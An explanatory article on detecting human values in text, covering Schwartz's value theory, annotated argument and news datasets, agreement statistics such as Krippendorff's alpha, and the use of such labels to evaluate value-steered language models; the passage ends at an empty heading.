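# Detecting Human Values in Text, and What It Teaches About Evaluating Value-Steered Language Models

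## What does it mean to detect a human value in a text?

Human value detection means deciding which values a piece of text appeals to, such as security, freedom, or respect for tradition. Researchers in argument mining, the branch of language processing that finds and analyses arguments, took it up in 2022. Social scientists now use it to study which values newspapers and political parties appeal to. More recently, researchers who steer language models towards chosen values have used the same kind of labelling to check whether the steering worked.

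Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, illustrate the task with the argument that social media is good for us because, although it might make people less polite, it makes our lives much easier. To follow this argument, a reader has to supply the unstated premise that an easy life is generally worth having. To agree with it, the reader also has to rank an easy life above politeness. Most of the same team reused the example in *SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2023), but replaced the easier life with free speech. The conclusion stayed the same, but the value behind it was now the freedom to decide one's own actions.

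That argument does at least include the word "politeness". Another of the 2022 examples is that anyone who commits a crime should be prosecuted, even if they felt forced to commit it. This argument mentions no value. It persuades only readers who connect it with one, and Kiesel and colleagues suggest behaving properly and living in a safe country. A different reader might well add justice.

Detecting a value here means identifying value expression. A text expresses a value when it appeals to that value, whether or not its author holds it. For example, a speechwriter can appeal to tradition without caring about it.

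### Schwartz's definition and the circle

Most of this work follows the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines a value as a belief about desirable end states or ways of behaving. The belief holds across situations, guides how people choose or judge actions, people and events, and has a rank among the person's other values. Security and independence fit this definition. Thirst doesn't, because it is a bodily need rather than a belief about what is desirable. A preference for blue ties is also excluded, because it applies only to ties.

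In a later summary, Schwartz (2022) adds that values carry feeling and that people are rarely conscious of them in everyday decisions. People become aware of their values when an action would serve one cherished value and hurt another. The social media argument is a little like this, because the concession about politeness reveals the ranking of values.

Schwartz's 1992 theory arranges ten values in a circle according to how compatible they are when a person tries to act on them together. Defying an authority serves both self-direction and stimulation, so those two are neighbours. It also violates conformity, which is therefore on the other side of the circle. On the circle's two main axes, openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement (pursuing one's own interests) is opposite self-transcendence (caring about the interests of others).

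*Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) expanded the ten values to nineteen. It treats the circle of values as a continuum, like a colour wheel, where the choice of dividing lines is partly arbitrary, and it adds finer divisions where theory and earlier survey data supported them. For instance, it splits security into personal and societal security. In an earlier study in Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for societal security strongly predicted a negative view of immigration's consequences, while concern for personal security did not predict it at all. Using a new questionnaire with 6,059 respondents in ten countries, the researchers could tell all nineteen values apart, and the values fell largely in the predicted order.

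| Higher-order group | Ten values (1992) | Nineteen values (2012), in order round the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction, stimulation, hedonism* | self-direction: thought; self-direction: action; stimulation; hedonism* |
| Self-enhancement | achievement, power | achievement; power: dominance; power: resources; face* |
| Conservation | security, conformity, tradition | security: personal; security: societal; tradition; conformity: rules; conformity: interpersonal; humility* |
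| Self-transcendence | benevolence, universalism | benevolence: caring; benevolence: dependability; universalism: concern; universalism: nature; universalism: tolerance |

*Values on a border between two groups. "Face" means protecting one's public image.

Kiesel and colleagues added a twentieth category, objectivity, and others would draw the list differently again.

The circle is a theory of people's motives that researchers tested with questionnaires, so it applies only loosely to texts. Even for people, Schwartz and colleagues warn that the distances around the circle may be unequal, so two values drawn opposite each other need not be the pair in sharpest conflict. Schwartz writes that people pursue competing values through different acts and at different times, but an argument can appeal to both in one sentence. Most of the arguments that Kiesel and colleagues collected do draw on values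 from both the half of the circle concerned with oneself and the half concerned with others. An argument can also trade off values on the same side of the circle. In Kiesel and colleagues' taxonomy, a comfortable life falls under personal security and politeness under interpersonal conformity, which both belong to conservation, so only the free-speech version of the example sets one side of the circle against the other.

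### Why argument mining took up values

In the simplest scheme used in the field, an argument has a conclusion, one or more premises that give reasons, and a stance, which records whether a premise is for or against the conclusion. One example from the 2022 dataset has the conclusion "We should adopt an austerity regime", the stance "pro", and a premise that austerity will reduce the country's deficit. Argument mining tries to recover such structures from running text. In the process described in *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), a system marks where each component begins and ends, identifies its type, determines which components are related, and labels each link as support or attack. Terms vary between projects. The annotation rules of *Swiss4Arg* (2026), a multilingual Swiss dataset, use "claim" instead of "conclusion" and describe a segment that contains a number or a named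 example as almost certainly a premise.

Two people who accept the same premise can still disagree about the conclusion, and their values may explain why. Kiesel and colleagues attach values to the premise, where they think the ethical reasoning happens. Their annotators found three values behind the austerity premise: having no debts, having a stable society, and being responsible. Someone who cares more about equality can accept that the deficit would fall and still not be persuaded.

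Theorists had formalised this idea two decades earlier. *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) starts from a model by Phan Minh Dung that consists of a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. In a dispute over taxes, one side might argue for raising them to promote equality and the other for lowering them to promote enterprise. Each argument attacks the other, so Dung's model yields two defensible positions and gives no ground for choosing between them.

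Bench-Capon added a set of values, a function *val* that assigns to each argument the value it promotes, and a set of audiences, each of which is simply a ranking of the values. He then separated attack from defeat:

*A defeats B for an audience if A attacks B and the audience does not prefer val(B) to val(A).*

An audience that ranks equality above enterprise accepts the tax rise, because the attack on the rise fails and the attack on the tax cut succeeds. An audience with the opposite ranking accepts the cut, and neither audience has made a mistake of logic or fact.

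Some conclusions in this model hold however an audience ranks the values. *Value-based Argumentation* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2021) describes three arguments that attack one another in a ring, two promoting one value and the third promoting another. If an audience prefers the third argument's value, the attack on that argument fails. If the audience prefers the other value, the third argument cannot defeat its target, which then defeats the third argument's attacker. The third argument stands either way, so people who rank the values differently can still agree on it. Factual arguments promote the value of truth, which every audience must rank first because any other ranking would allow wishful thinking.

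All of this takes *val* as given, but somebody has to say which value each argument promotes. A theorist can do this for a few hand-built examples, but thousands of real arguments have to be read and labeled. The 2022 paper was, to its authors' knowledge, the first to try to automate that task. They expected it to be difficult because values are numerous, vaguely defined and often implicit. They also had to relax the theory's assumption that each argument has exactly one value, because real arguments tend to appeal to several.

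The task has since spread to texts that are not arguments in the strict sense. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) uses single sentences from news articles and party manifestos. A news sentence saying that underwater noise harms marine animals appeals to universalism: nature, although it recommends nothing. The organisers of a 2024 shared task, described on Touché's page *Human Value Detection 2024*, also asked whether such sentences present the value as attained (fulfilled) or constrained (held back). The sentence about underwater noise presents it as constrained.

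### Scoring a detector

To score a detector, researchers compare its labels with reference labels, which are human labels usually merged from several annotators. Yeste and Rosso give a convenient set of round numbers. Suppose a value appears in 14% of manifesto sentences, and a classifier finds half of the sentences that express it while wrongly flagging 5% of those that do not. For 1,000 sentences this gives:

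| | Detector says yes | Detector says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value present | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Value absent | 43 | 817 | 860 |
| Total | 113 | 887 | 1,000 |

The value's prevalence is the share of sentences that express it, here 140 in 1,000, or 14%. The detector's count would give 11.3%.

The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of sentences with the value that the detector finds: 70 of 140, or 0.50. The false positive rate is the share of sentences without the value that it flags anyway, 43 of 860, or 0.05. Precision asks how far to trust a yes. Of the 113 sentences flagged, 70 really express the value, which makes 0.62. F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean,

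F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and comes to 0.55 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a detector cannot earn a high F1 by doing well on one and badly on the other.

Precision depends on how common the value is, even when the detector's error rates stay fixed. If the value appears in only 60 of 1,000 sentences, the same detector finds 30 of them and wrongly flags 47 of the other 940. Its precision drops to 0.39 and its F1 to 0.44. This matters in practice because most values are rare in most texts.

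Rarity also makes accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, nearly useless. On the American test arguments of the 2022 study, a fine-tuned BERT model, a standard text classifier of the time, had an accuracy of 0.92 across the individual values. A detector that never found any value would also have scored 0.92. Kiesel and colleagues therefore reported macro-F1, which averages over the values so that rare ones count as much as common ones, and compared BERT with a baseline that assigns every value to every argument. BERT scored 0.25, with a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.19, and the baseline scored 0.16.

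In these measures, an answer is right if it matches the reference labels and wrong if it doesn't, but the people who assigned those labels did not fully agree with each other. In the 2022 dataset, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### Value-steered models

A value-steered model is a language model that has been made to express a chosen value more, or less, than it otherwise would. The easiest way to do this is with a prompt. In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) told a model to write a short response in line with a named value. Other methods are further training and activation steering, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. In activation steering, researchers feed the model pairs of texts, one that expresses the value and one that does not, compute the difference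 in its internal activations, and add that difference to the activations while the model writes. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) built about 25,500 of their roughly 26,000 contrasting examples from the argument-mining data, so human value labels now help to make steered models as well as to test them. They also used the circle of values to test whether steering towards one value strengthens its neighbours and weakens its opposites.

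Whatever the method, a steered model produces ordinary prose, such as a piece of advice, which has no answer key. A reply steered towards security may never use the word, which can also appear in a reply about door locks. Someone or something therefore has to read the text and judge what it appeals to, as with the argument about prosecution. A tester can avoid this by making the model choose between fixed options, but its choices may differ from what it writes when answering freely. Testers can also ask users whether a reply reflects their values, but Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) point out in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* that users' answers mix up the values in a reply with its other qualities.

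Poole and Jahanbakhsh had to score 20,064 responses per steering method on nineteen values. That came to about 381,000 judgements per method, far more than human coders could reasonably supply, so they used a language model. Abbo and Belpaeme scored 1,000 dialogues with a trained classifier that had an F1 of 0.66. The average classifier score rose from 0.57 to 0.83, on a scale from 0 to 1, with their steering prompt.

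## How do annotators turn a text into value labels?

*Values in News and Political Manifestos* (Reitis-Münstermann, Schulze Brock and colleagues, 2024) discusses how to label the sentence "The traditional method to produce honey is much better for the environment." It treats universalism: nature as the main value, but says tradition is arguable too. Whether a dataset includes the tradition label for this sentence depends on what question the annotators answer and how the researchers merge their answers.

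### Fifty-four questions about each argument

Kiesel and colleagues' 2022 dataset, Webis-ArgValues-22, contains 5,270 arguments. Of these, 5,020 come from an American collection, for which crowdworkers wrote one argument for and one against a controversial topic. The researchers gathered the other 250 themselves: 50 from African editorials, 100 from the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, and 100 from an Indian website that prepares readers for group debates. They had already interpreted some of these texts before any annotator saw them. The African editorials seldom state their conclusions outright, so the researchers pieced them together from several sentences, and they translated the Chinese arguments by correcting a machine draft.

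The annotators worked on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They had to imagine someone using the premise to argue for or against the conclusion, then answer a yes/no question for each of 54 values. For the austerity argument, one question was, in effect, whether the speaker might answer "Because it is good to have no debts" if asked "Why is that good?"

The word "might" makes it easy to say yes, since the value only has to be a possible justification. The instructions countered this by calling one to five values typical and advising against more than ten. Annotators spent an average of 2 minutes 40 seconds on each argument, or about three seconds per question. If the honey sentence were a premise in this dataset, an annotator could say yes to protecting the environment, harmony with nature and respecting traditions without ranking them.

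Kiesel and colleagues required every worker to be in the US, as a check on their English. Each person first did three trial tasks, and the researchers rejected 5% of this work because workers had ignored the instructions. The researchers then chose 27 people to annotate most of the arguments. At least three people answered all the questions for each argument.

### Merging the answers with MACE

Kiesel and colleagues combined the annotators' labels with MACE, a statistical model that, unlike a majority vote, does not count every annotator equally. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) introduced it in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* because some crowdworkers choose bad labels to earn more.

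MACE, a model by Hovy and colleagues, estimates annotators' competence without an answer key. It assumes that each item has a true label that nobody observes. An annotator gives the true label with some probability, which MACE treats as their competence, and otherwise ignores the item and answers from habit, for instance by nearly always saying no. The model starts with provisional competences, uses them to estimate the true labels, then re-estimates the competences from those labels. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

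Suppose an annotator with a competence of 0.9 says that a value is present, and two annotators with a competence of 0.3 say that it is absent. Suppose also that all three say yes half the time when they answer from habit, and that presence and absence are equally likely beforehand. The first annotator's yes has a probability of 0.95 if the value is present and 0.05 if it is absent, a ratio of 19. Each no has a probability of 0.35 if the value is present and 0.65 if it is absent. Multiplying the ratios gives the odds that the value is present:

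19 × (0.35 / 0.65)² ≈ 5.5

This is a probability of about 0.85, so the one reliable annotator outvotes the other two.

MACE estimates competence from the answers alone, so in practice a competent annotator is one whose answers fit a pattern that others share. A careful person with an unusual reading can look much like a careless one. Kiesel and colleagues ran MACE separately for each value, which at least lets the same person count as reliable on health and unreliable on humility. They also checked the 48 arguments to which MACE had assigned more than ten values, and kept only the five to seven most prevalent values for each.

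Finally, they labeled each argument with the broader category of each of its values. The 54 values belong to 20 categories, so several values can merge into one label. For example, one Indian argument opposed torturing rapists because false accusations would lead to the torture of innocent people. Its values were a safe country, a stable society and being just, and the first two both became "security: societal".

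The austerity argument is about a country's deficit, but it gets the label "security: personal" because the taxonomy places "have no debts" under that value. Annotators didn't have to decide that the deficit was a personal matter. The value scholars who coded news for the European Commission used that category only for individuals, their families and their friends, so the same label covers different things in the two datasets.

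### Texts from other cultures

In *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2024) used the same interface to label 4,780 new arguments, which took 774,360 yes/no answers. Thirteen of the 27 original annotators returned. The extended dataset has 9,324 arguments from six sources, which the researchers had to adapt in quite different ways to fit the format of premise, conclusion and stance.

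| Source | Arguments | What the researchers did first |
|---|---|---|
| IBM-ArgQ-Rank-30kArgs, the American collection | 7,368 | Used the debate topics as conclusions |
| Conference on the Future of Europe, an EU debate platform | 1,098 | Found conclusions in English proposals and premises in users' comments |
| Group Discussion Ideas, the Indian website | 399 | Reworded and slightly shortened some arguments |
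| Nahj al-Balagha, a collection of Islamic religious texts | 279 | Extracted or distilled premises, wrote conclusions, translated from Farsi |
| Zhihu | 100 | Rephrased key points and translated from Chinese |
| *The New York Times* | 80 | Picked especially clear arguments from editorials about the pandemic |

The Nahj al-Balagha, originally in Arabic, contains sayings that tradition attributes to Ali ibn Abi Talib, a seventh-century Islamic leader. The researchers took extracts from Farsi translations, machine-translated them into English, and had native Farsi speakers review the result. They also rephrased a few statements to oppose the conclusion, which kept the collection balanced. Crowdworkers then judged which values lay behind the sayings.

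Kiesel and colleagues warned that annotators might misread the implied values of a text from another culture. As a safeguard, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues later had a co-author who is an expert on human values review 727 arguments on which the crowdworkers disagreed. These arguments came from the Nahj al-Balagha and *The New York Times*, or had merged labels to which MACE assigned low confidence. But reviewing disagreements can't catch a misreading that all the annotators share, and people from one country are likely to share some.

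### Scholars marking passages

For *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited people with research experience in values. In total, 66 annotators and 21 curators coded 2,354 news articles and 294 excerpts from party manifestos. The texts are in Bulgarian, Dutch, English, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Turkish, and each language had its own team.

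The researchers drew the articles from a large news database, and the leader of each team kept up to 300 that looked "value-laden". This saved the scholars from reading stock-market reports and sports results. Because the leaders chose political texts that looked rich in values, a value is probably more common in ValuesML than in news generally.

Annotators trained with written guidelines, flashcards at four levels of difficulty, and a speech by Ursula von der Leyen that everyone coded. They then highlighted passages, usually no longer than a sentence, and labeled each with one of Schwartz's nineteen values. Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues told them to code what is written, without guessing at the author's own values or reacting to single words. Annotators also had to ignore whether a statement was true, so the false claim that vitamin C prevents a COVID infection still counts as an appeal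 to personal security.

If a passage seemed to express several values, the annotator had to look for the dominant one, meaning the value the text expressed most directly. Annotators could add a second value only if they could not choose. One annotator might therefore label the honey sentence as universalism: nature and another as tradition.

A curator then settled the differences. If the annotators chose the same passage, value and attainment label, the software accepted the annotation automatically. Otherwise the curator could pick one version, keep both values, adjust the passage or delete the annotation. The curator could also add a value that all the annotators missed. Two scholars annotated 82% of the texts. Only one scholar annotated a further 12%, so the curator had no second annotation to compare for those texts.

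For the honey sentence, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues advise the curator to keep both values, reasoning that more information is better. Scharfbillig and colleagues describe a stricter policy, under which curators assigned several values only where the distinction between them was unclear. In either case, few sentences kept a second value. Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues (2024) report in *Overview of Touché 2024* that one team in the shared task left out every sentence with more than one value and lost only 6% of all sentences.

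### Attained and constrained

Annotators in ValuesML also recorded whether the text presents the value as attained or constrained. A value counts as attained if whatever the sentence describes contributes to fulfilling it, and this can be a plan, a promise or a demand. "We need to do more to protect the environment" counts as attained, even though it suggests that protection is lacking. "The evidence points now towards doom for the climate" counts as constrained.

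Both the value and its attainment can change with the wording. Under the guidelines, if a sentence describes an association that opposes abortion and promotes the value of life, annotators label it "tradition, attained". If a sentence emphasises that women find abortion services hard to obtain, they label it "universalism: concern, constrained". Annotators record how the text frames the activity and must set aside any view about which framing is fairer.

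Scharfbillig and colleagues considered coding whether the text treats the value positively or negatively, but found in a pilot that attainment was more informative. Annotators could also choose "undecided" for sentences such as "Skydiving has always appealed to me", which expresses a wish but leaves open whether the speaker will ever jump.

The rules favour the label "attained" in ambiguous cases. This probably accounts for some of the reason most values in the finished dataset are labelled "attained" more often than "constrained". Security is more often labelled "constrained", which is harder to attribute to the rules because they push labels the other way. Scharfbillig and colleagues suggest that political texts often invoke security by describing threats.

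The labels in Webis-ArgValues-22 don't show whether a value is being secured or harmed. For example, one of the dataset's African arguments is that South Africa's lockdown was too strict because the economic effects hit the most vulnerable people hardest. This argument is labeled with a comfortable life, a stable society and equality. An argument that praised a policy for securing all three would have the same labels.

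### From passages to sentences

For the 2024 shared task, software split the texts into 74,231 sentences and gave each sentence the label of every highlighted passage that overlapped it. A highlighted phrase therefore labels its whole sentence, and a passage that runs across two sentences labels both, even if one of them would express no value by itself. The file has 38 label columns, two for each of the nineteen values: attained and constrained. A 1 means that the sentence refers to the value in that way. An undecided reference, which occurs in only 0.2% of cases, becomes 0.5 in both columns.

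Some labels depend on text outside the sentence. In one example from the guidelines, a sentence about saving money expresses benevolence: caring only because the article is about parents who want to secure their children's future. Of the six teams that published a description of their system for the shared task, only one used the sequence of sentences. The others classified each sentence by itself, so the organisers scored them against labels that sometimes depended on text their systems never received.

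Four of those six teams also worked only with English machine translations. The annotators of these texts had read the originals, so if a translation loses an appeal to tradition, the label for tradition remains and the classifier appears to have missed it. The Zhihu and Nahj al-Balagha arguments were translated before annotation. If the translation changed a meaning, the labels may fit the English text but not the original, and no test on the English text would reveal the problem.

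The language teams differed widely in how often they found a value, from 86% of Hebrew sentences to only 30% of French ones. Touché (2024) lists the differences between teams as one of the challenges of the data. Scharfbillig and colleagues think that news coverage, conventions of public debate and the annotators' own sensitivity may all contribute. Each team coded only its own language, so these percentages don't show how much each factor contributed. The project also translated similar passages into English to compare them and asked the team leaders to review those with conflicting labels, but this review didn't change the number of annotations.

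### Scoring actions from −1 to +1

For *ValueNet*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) had annotators judge everyday situations, to help build chatbots that take values into account. The 21,374 items are short descriptions, averaging twelve words, from an existing collection about social norms. The researchers selected them by searching for words related to each of Schwartz's original ten values, so each scenario already had a value to ask annotators about.

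Four crowdworkers read each scenario alongside the definition of a value and answered yes, no or unrelated according to how the scenario would affect that value. The researchers recorded these answers as +1, −1 and 0, and kept a scenario only if at least three workers agreed. The fractional scores in the paper are predictions from models trained on these labels.

The keyword search makes the task more manageable, but it excludes scenarios that appeal to a value without using any of the keywords. It also limits which values workers can label in a scenario. If "traditional" had brought the honey sentence into the dataset under tradition, workers would have labeled it only for tradition, not for nature.

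Requiring three matching answers removes scenarios that people read differently. Qiu and colleagues also released a version of the dataset that restores them with the label "unrelated" (zero). A zero in that version can mean that the value is irrelevant or that the workers disagreed.

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues compare a ValueNet scenario to the conclusion of an argument and the scenario's score to a stance. A ValueNet worker might judge whether saying "I miss mom" serves benevolence, but doesn't have to identify the reason someone gave for saying it. In the argument datasets, annotators attach the value to the reason given for the conclusion.

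### What a missing label means

| | Webis-ArgValues-22 and Touché23-ValueEval | ValuesML | ValueNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Crowdworkers in the US | Scholars of values | Crowdworkers |
| Unit in the data | Argument | Sentence | One-sentence scenario |
| Meaning of a label | The value might justify the premise | The value is dominant in a passage that touches the sentence | The scenario helps or hinders the value |
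| Values considered | All 54, one at a time | Nineteen, usually choosing one | One, chosen by keyword |
| Direction | None | Attained, constrained or undecided | +1, −1 or 0 |

In Touché23-ValueEval, 94% of arguments have at least two of the 54 values and only 18 arguments have none, while about half of the sentences in ValuesML have none. Much of this gap must come from the texts themselves, since arguments give reasons and many news sentences merely report events. But a missing label also means different things in the two datasets. If an argument lacks the label for tradition, the annotators considered tradition and their merged answer was no, while in ValuesML a missing label can mean that a scholar noticed the appeal to tradition but judged another value more important. If a curator labels the honey sentence only as universalism: nature, a classifier that also finds tradition there will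 lose points for an answer that the guidelines describe as arguable.

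## How often do annotators agree?

Suppose two annotators read the same 100 sentences and look for appeals to tradition. Each marks five sentences, and three of the five are the same. They agree on 96 of the 100 sentences, but that figure is high mainly because it includes 93 sentences that neither of them marked. They disagree about four of the seven sentences that at least one of them marked.

Raw agreement is a poor guide when a value is rare, because two people who each marked five of 100 sentences at random would still agree on about 90 of them.

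### Correcting for chance

Krippendorff's alpha compares the annotators' disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

In the example, the observed disagreement is 4 in 100, or 0.04. The expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 200 (10 yes and 190 no) differ, which is 2 × (10/200) × (190/199), or about 0.095. Alpha is 1 − 0.04/0.095, or about 0.58.

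Cohen's kappa starts from agreement instead:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Each annotator says yes 5% of the time and no 95%, so they would agree by chance with probability 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905. Kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), which is also about 0.58. Cohen's kappa needs two annotators who labeled the same items. Fleiss's kappa is a version for larger groups. Alpha works for larger groups too and allows missing labels, so it suits projects in which no annotator labels every item.

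Four disagreements lower alpha much less when the value is common. If each annotator marked 50 of 100 sentences and 48 were the same, alpha would be 0.92. If each marked five and none were the same, they would still agree on 90% of the sentences, but alpha would be slightly below zero.

These figures are related to classifiers' F1 scores. If one annotator's labels for tradition were the reference, the other annotator would have a precision and recall of 3/5, and therefore an F1 of 0.60. For a rare value that both annotators mark equally often, F1 and kappa are close.

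Even after correcting for chance, agreement scores for rare and common values aren't comparable. Two annotators might each find 80% of the sentences that express a value and wrongly mark 2% of the others, with independent errors. If 20% of the sentences express the value, their kappa is 0.67. At 5% it falls to 0.52, and at 2% to 0.35, because their false marks then outnumber their correct ones. The annotators are equally skilled in all three cases, so a low alpha for a rare value is only weak evidence that people find the value vague.

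### Similar figures from different tasks

The crowdworkers who labeled Webis-ArgValues-22 reached an alpha of 0.49. This average gives each of the 54 values equal weight, even though "be just" is behind a quarter of the American arguments and "be neat and tidy" is behind only about ten of the 5,020 arguments. Kiesel and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the complexity of judging 54 values at once, since workers sometimes confused values despite the descriptions. They suggest training annotators for later datasets on the arguments that caused the most disagreement.

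The value scholars who coded ValuesML had almost the same alpha, 0.486, but it measures something different, because Scharfbillig and colleagues compared two annotators' labels only where both had highlighted passages that shared at least half of their words. In one such pair, one annotator highlighted a clause about getting qualified drivers behind the wheel to take children to school, and chose universalism: concern. The other highlighted the whole sentence, which also mentions testing requirements critical to safety, and chose security: societal. Requiring the passages to match exactly would have left about half as many pairs and changed alpha by only about 0.02.

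A passage that only one annotator highlighted doesn't affect the result. If one scholar highlights 20 passages in an article and another highlights 10, and eight of these overlap, alpha depends on the labels of the eight pairs, not on the other 14 passages. The 0.486 therefore measures how well the scholars agreed on which value a passage expressed, once both had found a value there. The crowdworkers' 0.49 also reflects disagreement about whether a value was there at all, so the two figures don't show that crowdworkers and scholars were equally consistent.

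Publications about ValuesML also give two different sets of figures for the same annotations. In their overview of the 2024 shared task, Kiesel and colleagues report an overall alpha of 0.546, with a range from 0.367 for the German team to 0.696 for the Greek team. Yeste and Rosso cite 0.486, with a range from 0.340 to 0.680. Scharfbillig and colleagues make clear that the higher figures are for Schwartz's ten original values and the lower ones for the nineteen refined values. The task overview prints the ten-value alphas beside the frequencies of the nineteen values without mentioning this, so readers could easily mistake them for agreement on the labels that the competing systems had to predict.

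To calculate the higher figures, the researchers merged the refined values into the original ones, with humility under conformity and face under power. An annotator who chose security: personal then counts as agreeing with one who chose security: societal. Estimating chance agreement from the frequencies of the values in the finished dataset gives disagreement on roughly 47% of the paired passages under the nineteen refined values and roughly 39% under the ten original ones. About five in six disagreements therefore remained after the merge, like the one between universalism and security in the sentence about school buses.

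For unordered labels, alpha normally counts every mismatch as equally serious. It can also count near misses as less serious, which sometimes changes the result a great deal. In *Increasing Coverage and Precision of Textual Information in Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (2023), people rated the names of things from 1 to 5. Their average kappa was 0.79, but their alpha was 0.96 when the calculation took the scale into account. Researchers could do something similar with the Schwartz circle, so that confusing tradition with conformity would count as a smaller disagreement than confusing it with stimulation.

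### Agreement within and between language teams

| Language team | Alpha, ten values | Alpha, nineteen values | Sentences with any value |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.367 | 0.340 | 53.3% |
| English | 0.409 | 0.371 | 30.6% |
| Dutch | 0.411 | 0.380 | 36.6% |
| Turkish | 0.463 | 0.408 | 47.3% |
| Bulgarian | 0.495 | 0.473 | 64.1% |
| Hebrew | 0.557 | 0.533 | 85.9% |
| Italian | 0.610 | 0.609 | 63.2% |
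| French | 0.685 | 0.656 | 30.4% |
| Greek | 0.696 | 0.680 | 61.5% |
| All | 0.546 | 0.486 | 51.2% |

The French and English datasets have almost the same share of sentences with a value, but the French annotators agreed far more often. The Hebrew dataset has nearly three times the French share, and its annotators' alpha is between the English and French alphas.

Each alpha measures agreement within one team, so even a high one doesn't show that two teams would label a text alike. For example, everyone in one team might label the sentence about traditional honey as universalism: nature, while everyone in another labels it as tradition. Agreement within each team would be perfect, even though the teams chose different labels. This can easily happen when colleagues discuss recurring cases and settle on a rule. The ValuesML project tried to prevent it by having team leaders meet weekly to discuss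 difficult cases and agree on solutions for all the languages.

The Greek labels show how hard it is to tell whether this worked. The Greek team had the highest alpha, and its dataset has interpersonal conformity in 4.6% of sentences, while no other team's share is above 1.6%. Two Greek passages that Scharfbillig and colleagues print may help explain this. One reports that the leaders of Ukraine and Britain signed a trade agreement, and the other that an American official urged Turkey to reduce tensions. Both are labeled conformity: interpersonal, while a German passage about Turkey's wish to bring the Russian and Ukrainian presidents together is labeled universalism: tolerance. If the Greek team had its own rule for diplomacy, it would have raised both the team's agreement and its count of interpersonal conformity. But the team also had more articles about the EU and international relations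 than any other, so the texts probably account for some of the difference.

These passages come from the project's comparison of similar passages across languages. The software grouped them by the words their English translations shared, so one group could contain different statements about the same politicians. Different labels within a group may therefore all be correct, so the comparison can't provide an alpha for agreement between teams. Several teams would have to label the same articles in translation to measure that agreement.

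Yeste and Rosso partly avoid the problem because their main example, the difference between manifestos and news, holds within each language and therefore within each team. The problem is harder to avoid when training an automatic judge on these labels. A classifier trained only on the Hebrew labels would probably find values in many more sentences of a model's output than one trained only on the French labels.

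### Moral foundations

Moral foundations theory is another common basis for coding texts. It divides moral concerns into five foundations, each with a virtue and a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation.

*Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) reanalyzed the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, in which 23 trained annotators labeled 35,108 tweets on seven topics. Most tweets had three or four annotators. Agreement, measured by alpha, was low to moderate for every foundation and lowest for authority, loyalty and purity, which the researchers take as a sign that these three are more subjective. But these three are also the rarest, which could explain part of the gap. Annotators chose authority and loyalty in about 14% of annotations and purity in 9%, compared with roughly 20% for care and fairness.

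The corpus's creators published a Fleiss's kappa for each virtue and vice within each topic. Three of the topics give an idea of the range:

| Virtue / vice | Black Lives Matter | 2016 US election | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care / harm | 0.42 / 0.39 | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.10 / 0.37 |
| Fairness / cheating | 0.53 / 0.49 | 0.44 / 0.41 | 0.03 / 0.16 |
| Loyalty / betrayal | 0.64 / 0.36 | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.11 / 0.13 |
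| Authority / subversion | 0.54 / 0.53 | 0.18 / 0.23 | −0.10 / 0.08 |
| Purity / degradation | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.19 / 0.22 | 0.10 / 0.07 |

The published figures for the whole corpus are identical to those for tweets about Hurricane Sandy in every category. This is probably a copying error, so it is safer to use the figures for each of the other topics separately.

Loyalty has the highest kappa in the tweets about Black Lives Matter, but annotators hardly agreed on it in the hate-speech tweets. Only purity and degradation have low kappas in every topic, never above 0.28. An overall figure for a foundation therefore depends heavily on which texts the researchers collected. *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024), a Chinese counterpart, also reports high kappas for about half of its topics and lower ones for the rest. It suggests that the topics with high kappas were more explicitly moral.

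Both teams also report PABAK, a kappa adjusted for prevalence and bias. For a yes/no label, it equals twice the raw agreement minus one. Only ten of the 4,961 tweets in the hate-speech collection were labeled as fairness by at least half of the annotators. Fairness has a kappa of 0.03 there but a PABAK of 0.94, which mainly reflects agreement that fairness is absent. The two imaginary annotators who each marked five sentences, with none in common, would have a PABAK of 0.80.

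*Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) describes the PABAK values as medium for both the Twitter corpus and the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, whose annotators had to divide fairness into equality and proportionality. The paper combines the corpora and assigns a foundation to a text if at least one annotator chose it. This rule has a large effect when agreement is only moderate. In the tradition example, seven sentences would count under it, but only three would if both annotators had to agree. The Twitter corpus itself used a threshold of half the annotators, so two out of four were enough.

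Coding arguments by moral foundation seems to be difficult too. Kiesel and colleagues mention that Kobbe and colleagues tried it in 2020 and found low agreement because the foundations were vague. Kiesel and colleagues hoped that more specific values would help. Their alpha of 0.49 doesn't show whether greater specificity helped, because they didn't have the same annotators code the same arguments under both schemes.

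### How much agreement is enough?

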